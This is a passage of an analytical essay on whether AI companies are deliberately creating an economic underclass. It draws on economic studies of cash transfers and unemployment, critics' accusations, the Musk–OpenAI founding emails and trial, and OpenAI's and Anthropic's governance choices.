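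Governments could also tax the people who gain most from building AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which pay rises faster than output for engineers and others who build AI, and falls for workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff. Output in the model grows enough that taxing the AI builders could leave every group better off than before AI. Keeping replaceable workers at their old standard of living would require a tax rate that rose at first and then fell as AI builders became richer.

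If one company had a monopoly on AI, its profits would at first be too small to compensate these workers but would later be enough. Jackson and Kanik find that restoring competition, or taxing away all the monopoly profit, would be better for the people who build AI. Their model assumes that taxes do not make anyone work less and that AI always needs human builders, so it fits the next few years better than an economy in which AI builds its own successors.

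### Living on payments

City Journal argues that the payments themselves could create an underclass. It predicts that people will keep finding new jobs, and argues that the real danger is that panic over AI will lead politicians to build a welfare state that discourages work. It cites evidence that larger transfer programs reduce work more than small ones, and that American welfare reform in the 1990s moved millions of single mothers into work. It also says that people who already live without working are more prone to drug use and crime, and that a universal basic income would support that way of life.

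The objection that a large UBI would discourage work is reasonable if there are plenty of jobs. Participants in OpenResearch's study worked a little less, and a permanent payment of $20,000 could have a bigger effect. But if AI has taken the jobs, people would be out of work with or without the payments.

There is also good evidence that unconditional money does not encourage crime. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits equally among its members in 1996. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee et al., 2010) compared children whose families got the money with neighboring children whose families did not. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year was associated with about one more year of schooling by age 21 and a 22 percent lower chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17. Parents did not work less. However, these children grew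 up expecting to find jobs, so they had an obvious reason to stay in school.

A deeper objection is that people need work for more than money. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before. They were also very poor, so losing work may not fully explain the decline. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann later used German surveys from the 1980s to show that unemployment made men unhappy mostly for reasons other than lost income.

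Retired people also live without work, usually without such a large fall in happiness. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied status by following Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. These people spent their days much as before but became markedly more satisfied with their lives, probably because nobody expects a retired person to have a job. In Britain, Andrew Clark found that unemployed people were less unhappy where more of the people around them were also out of work.

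This suggests that much of the harm could disappear if having no job became normal. It is also a reason to prefer payments that everyone receives by right, since a dividend on shares carries less shame than a benefit for people who have failed to find work.

An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh suggests otherwise. The refugees had very little chance of paid work, so being without a job was already normal. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues report that they offered some refugees a job and gave others about the same amount of money without one. The job substantially improved mental health, while the money alone did not. About two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

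That is an argument for Clark's plan to pay for more teachers and nurses rather than relying on cash alone. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to feel useful, while people with money and freedom could raise children, study or run a club. Retirees already do these things, though most of them first spent decades working. Nobody has observed a prosperous society in which most people never expect to earn a living.

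## Whether the concentration of power is deliberate

People who say that AI companies are deliberately creating an underclass may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| What "deliberate" can mean | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Companies aim to automate all paid work | Stated goals, product plans, and the tests developers try to do well on |
| Leaders foresee that this will harm many people and go on anyway | Forecasts they believed before they decided to continue |
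| Leaders want a few people, perhaps themselves, to control AI | Voting rights, contracts, and private messages about who decides |
| Leaders want an underclass to exist | Plans that depend on people staying poor, or opposition to remedies that would cost the leaders nothing |

Most of the evidence people cite against AI companies is consistent with concentration of power being a side effect of what they want rather than their aim. A factory owner who dumps dye into a river to save money, for example, would be just as happy if the fish survived. If the owner knows the dye kills fish, the owner is to blame for their deaths without having wanted them. Someone who poisons the river to ruin a fishing village, by contrast, wants the fish dead and would be disappointed if they lived.

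### What the accusers say

On the left, the economist Martin Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, accuses technology billionaires of being "happy to destroy our lives in pursuit of mega-profits and a fantasy future," in which AGI soon brings plenty for all and lets trillions of beings settle in space. He argues that they have used their wealth and political allies to win tax cuts, subsidies for data centers and the gutting of programs against inequality. If he is right about those programs, the billionaires have helped remove protection that displaced workers would need. But he groups together people with different views and aims, including both Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will not cause lasting unemployment, and Dario Amodei, who thinks it might and wants to tax those who gain from it.

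Like Hart-Landsberg, Joel Kotkin accuses the technology companies of seeking control, but he writes from the right, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He compares the companies to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta, with today's politicians as the weak king. He thinks the companies' owners fear a strong president who might hamper their "drive for supreme power and ever more gargantuan profits." Hart-Landsberg sees an alliance between the billionaires and President Trump, whereas Kotkin thinks the companies have more power than Trump and notes that their employees mostly support the Democrats.

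The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, traces the concentration of power to around 2012, when researchers found that AI improved a lot with more data and computing power. The companies that already had the most of both then hired the leading researchers and came to dominate the main conferences. The field settled on the idea that bigger is better, which the institute calls no coincidence because it suits the companies that can afford to be big. The institute accuses "tech oligarchs" of relying on "a wholesale rewriting of our social and economic foundations," including redesigning jobs so that human skill counts for less. It wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses, a claim that is hard to maintain given Anthropic's results since then. But its accusation does not depend on AI working well, since an employer can use a mediocre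 system to justify paying people less.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao compares the AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they too take resources that aren't theirs, exploit labor, control what people can find out, and justify all of it by the need to beat a worse empire. Her reporting also suggests that some builders' motives have little to do with money. According to one of her sources, cited by Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture."

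The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology that nobody voted for. Torres objects to the lack of consent, and that objection would hold even if the companies' intentions were good. None of the five accusations requires anyone to want an underclass.

### Competition as the rival explanation

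The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton expects much the same outcome as the accusers but blames nobody in particular. He predicts that the rich will replace workers with AI, and that profits will rise sharply while most people lose out. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) quote this remark in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and agree with him, arguing that an economy built around growth will push AI toward profit and speed whatever its developers value.

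*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports an interview in which Amodei said that power had become concentrated in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident," and that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading the companies. Chance may well explain why Amodei runs a leading AI company and some equally able researcher does not, but it explains less well why there are so few leading companies, since their founders worked hard to get ahead.

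Competition can produce an outcome nobody wants. Suppose two AI companies each choose between selling tools that help workers and selling agents that replace them. The table shows one company's yearly profit, using invented numbers.

| | Rival sells tools | Rival sells replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells tools | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Company sells replacements | $16 billion | $7 billion |

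Each company earns more by selling replacements, whatever its rival does. Both therefore sell them and make $7 billion each, when they could have made $10 billion each if both had sold only tools, so they ought to welcome a law that restricted them both to tools.

But replacing workers might open up a much larger market, so that each company would earn $14 billion if both sold replacements. They would then prefer this to both selling tools, and would have good reason to fight the law. Competition would still speed up the change, but the companies would want it anyway.

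A good way to test the competition defense is to look at how companies respond to rules that would also bind their rivals. Some people in the industry do act as if they were trapped by competition. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies organized a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow down the most advanced AI before competition made restraint impossible. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). However, the letter was about losing control of AI research, not jobs. On jobs, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would say whether it supported the taxes that members of Congress have proposed, and OpenAI's president helps fund a campaign group that opposes strict regulation.

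Scott thinks even the letter would entrench the companies, because the government would depend on them to define the dangers and write the rules. That could happen, but this reasoning makes the accusation very hard to disprove, because a company would count as seeking power whether it opposed regulation or asked for it.

The leaders also chose to join the race they now describe as unavoidable. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message, sent before OpenAI existed, in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Musk was also afraid of Google's AI company, DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress," according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship'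 revealed in emails from 2016*. They founded OpenAI partly to stop one company from controlling AGI. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. Although each new company had a reason to exist, it also gave the others another rival to keep up with.

### Whether automating all work is the goal

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it has tried to build AGI itself. A company that builds AGI by this definition has built something that could replace most workers. The definition covers only what AGI can do, so it leaves open how many people would still have jobs.

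The tests that developers use are also built around occupations. Sun describes the AI Productivity Index, which scores models on the work of investment banking associates, management consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers 44 occupations, from real estate broker to news analyst. Experts compare an AI's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads this kind of testing at OpenAI, told Sun that no model matched the professionals when the company released GDPval, and that within months its models were winning more than 80 percent of the comparisons.

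Sun argues that such tests influence research as well as measure it, because researchers want high scores. A test of how well AI helps people would time professionals with and without it, then compare the quality of their work. In GDPval, the AI does the task instead of the professional, though OpenAI's researchers have also estimated how much time experts could save by correcting an AI's drafts. GDPval's design is decent evidence that OpenAI wants models that can do whole pieces of professional work alone, but anyone who wanted to warn the public about job losses would need the same test.

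The start-up Mechanize openly aims to "enable the full automation of the economy," and its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told The New York Times that he wanted this to happen "as fast as possible," according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. Fortune reports that the company measured its potential market by adding up everyone's wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. On those figures, a tool that made every worker worldwide 10 percent more productive would be worth roughly $6 trillion a year, a tenth as much as replacing them all. If investors accept this arithmetic, they will prefer companies that replace workers.

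Mechanize is tiny, though, and OpenAI may not share its aims. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in June that automating everything was not the future they wanted. There are reasons to treat such statements with some caution. Sun mentions self-deleting private chats in which technology executives boast about the roles they plan to automate. Amodei apparently expects automation to reach the people building it. He has written that it may be feasible to pay people long after they stop "providing economic value in the traditional sense," and that Anthropic is considering what to do about its own employees.

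Mechanize openly aims to automate all paid work. Larger developers want AI that could do nearly all of it, but OpenAI's leaders deny wanting AI to actually do everything.

### Whether companies could choose to help workers instead

Two economists think developers can choose what kind of AI to build. If developers had no such choice, it would make little sense to call the resulting concentration of power deliberate.

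Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the study of ADP's payroll records, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI researchers have been too keen to imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish its conversation from a human's. Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. The Greeks would have had plenty of free pots and tunics, but no vaccines or aircraft, because nobody was making those yet. Most of the improvement in living standards since then came from doing things people could not do before. When machines add new abilities, people also keep their bargaining power, since the machines are worth less without people. The trap is that people lose this power when machines imitate them instead, and then cannot easily demand a change of direction.

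In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson similarly argue that technology develops in the direction that powerful people choose. Taxes are one influence on that direction. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes took at least a quarter of what employers spent on labor but, after the 2017 tax cuts, only about 5 percent of the income from equipment and software.

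Suppose a worker would do a job for $45,000 after tax, and software to do the same job costs $55,000 before tax. With a 25 percent tax on the wage, the employer pays $60,000 for the worker. With a 5 percent tax, the software costs about $58,000. The employer buys the software, although the worker would have been $10,000 cheaper without taxes. A government could reverse that decision by changing the tax rates, without any new technology.

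The ADP data fit this view, since young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where people used AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. But the same Claude models did both. Whether AI helps workers or replaces them therefore depends in large part on choices by employers and users that the developer cannot make for them.

The founders of Mechanize, quoted by Sun, reply that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves," or wait for others to do it. They think companies will inevitably build AI that replaces workers because it will be far more useful than AI that assists them. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* and co-founded an AI start-up, compares this view to the belief that God has already decided who will be saved. He argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, and he suspects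 that determinism is mainly an excuse for people who lack courage.

Mechanize has a point about individual companies. An assistant that needs correcting every hour is a tool, but if its developer improves it until it needs correcting once a month, it can replace most of a team. A developer that refused to make that improvement would probably lose customers to one that did. The same research may therefore produce both better assistants and replacements for workers, which is a serious problem for Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu.

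Even if competition leaves a single company no choice, a whole society may still have one. A British cotton mill that stopped hiring small children in 1830 would have had higher costs than its competitors. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, which largely removed that disadvantage because the mills' competitors had to comply too. AI is harder to regulate this way because developers compete across borders. Even so, a tax or a law could delay the replacement of workers by ten years, which would matter a great deal to a 55-year-old nearing retirement.

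### Going on despite foreseeing harm

There is much better evidence that AI leaders foresee serious harm. Altman wrote in 2021 that most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt. Policy has hardly adapted since, and OpenAI has kept building. Amodei has warned of an underclass while Anthropic has released products for specific kinds of office work. According to Angelo, the company launched tools for sales and finance in February 2026, and for human resources and investment banking later that month.

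The Model Penal Code, which has shaped criminal law in many American states, has useful categories for describing how deliberate an action is, although nobody is suggesting these warnings are evidence of a crime. People act purposely if they want a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They act recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, well short of practical certainty. The question is therefore whether he and other leaders are justified in taking the risk.

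AI companies have two main defenses. One is that AI will also cure diseases and make goods cheap, a future that Sun says motivates many of their employees. The other is that somebody else would build it anyway. That defense is weaker for a leading company than for a follower, because the leader sets the pace that the others try to match.

Many employees seem to share the leaders' fears. In her introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Sun, Qureshi reports that almost every AI researcher she asked had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. Sun says in the interview that the industry has spread the belief that people without shares in a leading AI company will lose their economic leverage, and that their children will too. This belief draws talented people into those companies, so fear of an underclass may be speeding up the work that could create one.

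Sun also investigated what OpenAI did with research that might have been embarrassing. Chris Lehane, an experienced lobbyist, joined the company in April 2024. Multiple sources told her that he and his team then appeared to give low priority to several studies that could have produced unflattering results. The topics included:

- AI's effects on the environment
- differences in ChatGPT use between men and women, and between cities and rural areas
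- how ChatGPT guides people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

An employee who worked with Lehane told Sun that Lehane would respond to papers about AI's downsides by saying the company would not release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it." Lehane described his approach differently, saying he wanted OpenAI's economists to inform public policy rather than do "niche" academic work. He called this "applied physics, not theoretical physics."

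Both accounts could be true, since a company can avoid awkward research by calling it niche. But the evidence falls well short of showing a cover-up. Sun's sources are anonymous, and she does not report that OpenAI found that AI would impoverish people and then hid the result. Only the career study and the long-run forecasts have much to do with an underclass. She describes something closer to a company not wanting to know. That would make it harder to prove that its leaders foresaw the harm, but it would hardly excuse them, especially as Altman had already predicted it in public.

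Anthropic has been more willing to publish bad news about its own product. Sun mentions an experiment in which junior engineers who relied on AI to code did not finish much faster and understood their work less well. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such findings, but doing so also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about these effects.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about control

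The best evidence about control comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, which accused them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. OpenAI defended itself partly by publishing the founders' old messages, and Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, with each side selecting material that would hurt the other.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that building AGI would take billions of dollars, more than a nonprofit could easily raise. They discussed creating a for-profit company and giving Musk a majority stake. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to about 16 people, which would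 have cut his share of the votes to a quarter.

Under Musk's own terms, adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of his four appointees could have kept newcomers out. Sutskever and Brockman were therefore right to worry that he might never give up control.

On September 20, 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan for a for-profit OpenAI gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship," and they argued that OpenAI should not be set up so that Musk could create one. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect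 of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or stay with OpenAI, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

Altman testified at the trial that when the founders asked Musk who would take control if he died, Musk said, "maybe I should pass it to my children," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman is Musk's opponent and was recalling the conversation years later. If his account is accurate, the remark is the closest thing in the case to a plan for hereditary power over AGI, though it sounds more like an unprepared answer.

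Brockman's journal is less flattering to OpenAI. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his OpenAI stake was now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He also wrote that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit company, but without Musk. Local News Matters reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited this evidence when she sent the case to trial.

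*The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) includes longer extracts, which show Brockman considering whether to promise Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He thought the promise would be a lie if they created a company three months later. OpenAI says he and Sutskever never made the promise. This context makes Brockman look more scrupulous than Musk's lawyers suggested, but it does not soften the line about a billion dollars.

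On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but the judge agreed with its unanimous finding and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

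The messages are strong evidence that the founders thought of AGI as a source of enormous power and fought over who would have it. Musk asked for control, and his colleagues refused partly because they thought nobody should have that much control. Workers' livelihoods played no part in these arguments. The founders were worried about a dictatorship, which could exist with or without an underclass.

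### The profit cap and voting rights

The companies' later actions are also evidence. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of investors and employees at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit. It removed the cap in 2025.

The cap mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. Suppose investors put in $10 billion. If their stake grew to $500 billion, they would keep all of it with or without the cap. If it grew to $5 trillion, the cap would have let them keep $1 trillion and sent the other $4 trillion to the nonprofit. By removing the cap, OpenAI gave up its main protection against private owners keeping the gains if it succeeded on the scale that people who fear an underclass have in mind.

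In return, the nonprofit received shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026, and it still formally controls the company. It now benefits from OpenAI's ordinary success as well as from extreme success. OpenAI's lawyers said at the trial that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. That may be true, since investors prefer unlimited returns. But the cap was a promise about what OpenAI would do if it became extremely successful, and OpenAI dropped it once that began to look possible. The charter also commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power," and that commitment is less reliable if OpenAI considers competition a good enough reason to abandon such promises.

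Anthropic's founders have kept control through a jointly held share that gives them a majority of most shareholder votes. They might want those votes to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety, or because they like having power. The voting arrangement would look the same either way. Sutskever and Brockman made this point to Musk when they argued that even if he sincerely didn't want to control AGI, it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let him.

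### Whether anyone wants an underclass

Nothing in the founders' messages, the companies' published plans or Sun's reporting shows an AI leader hoping that people will become poor. AI leaders also have less to gain from poverty than employers once did. Marx argued that factory owners benefited from high unemployment because the unemployed would take any job, which kept wages down. That benefit disappears if machines do all the work, because the owner no longer pays wages.

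A large and angry underclass would also be dangerous to the rich. In March 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that he would tell his peers in private that "the country could blow up politically" and that none of them would make any money if it did. This danger gives the rich a selfish reason to prevent an underclass, which is more believable than a generous one. It also gives them a reason to pay for surveillance and security, which would protect them without helping the poor.

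Besiroglu's hopes are harder to classify. When asked how people would get money in a fully automated economy, he suggested "rents, dividends, and government welfare," according to HackSignal's *AI Startup Mechanize Sparks Controversy with Vision of Full Work Automation*. The poorer half of American households own almost no shares, so most of them would depend on welfare. Besiroglu expects the economy to produce so much that they would live very well. Someone who thinks people need a way to rise by their own efforts might still call them an underclass, and Besiroglu wants that future. Qureshi also reports that a few people in the industry hope machines will eventually be in charge instead of humans. They would accept a far greater loss of human power than most accusers describe, though not because they want anyone to be poor.

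Defenders of the leaders point to the leaders' warnings and support for redistribution. Altman proposed taxing companies and land in 2021. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper suggested higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund. But such proposals cost a company nothing until they become bills, and when Sun asked for examples of specific legislation that OpenAI supported, its spokesperson declined to give any.

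Amodei and Anthropic's six other co-founders have gone further by pledging to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Keeping the pledge would cost each of them a fortune, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to enrich themselves. The pledge is weaker evidence that they don't want power. A founder with $20 billion would still have $4 billion, and the founders' special voting share earns no profit, so giving away their other wealth need not reduce their votes. Donors also choose who receives their money, so a laid-off paralegal has no claim on it, whereas she would have a claim on money raised by a tax. Sun reports that Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars to nonprofits, many of which work on preventing AI catastrophes.

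Leaders who warn about a harm could still intend it, although some people infer otherwise. Amodei says that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest." That is plausible for warnings that a model might help someone build a weapon, since customers don't want dangerous products. It is less plausible for warnings about jobs, because saying that AI could soon do half of all entry-level office work also suggests to employers that it may be worth buying. Investors took that possibility seriously in February 2026, when Anthropic's new office tools set off a sell-off that wiped about a trillion dollars from the value of software companies.

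A warning can be both sincere and good for business. It makes a secret plan less likely, because anyone planning to impoverish the public would gain little by alerting people. But it also shows that the speaker has foreseen the harm, so the more weight people give to Amodei's warnings, the harder it is to say that Anthropic did not know it might cause such harm.

Nor can we make the opposite inference, that people who profit from a harm must intend it. Early car makers grew rich while putting many blacksmiths and stable hands out of work, but their aim was to sell cars. Everyone who owns part of a successful AI company will profit, including those who dread creating an underclass, so profiting doesn't show that an owner wants one. It does give all of them a motive to keep automating, to avoid looking too closely at the results, and to believe that somebody else would have done it anyway,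 whether or not that is true.
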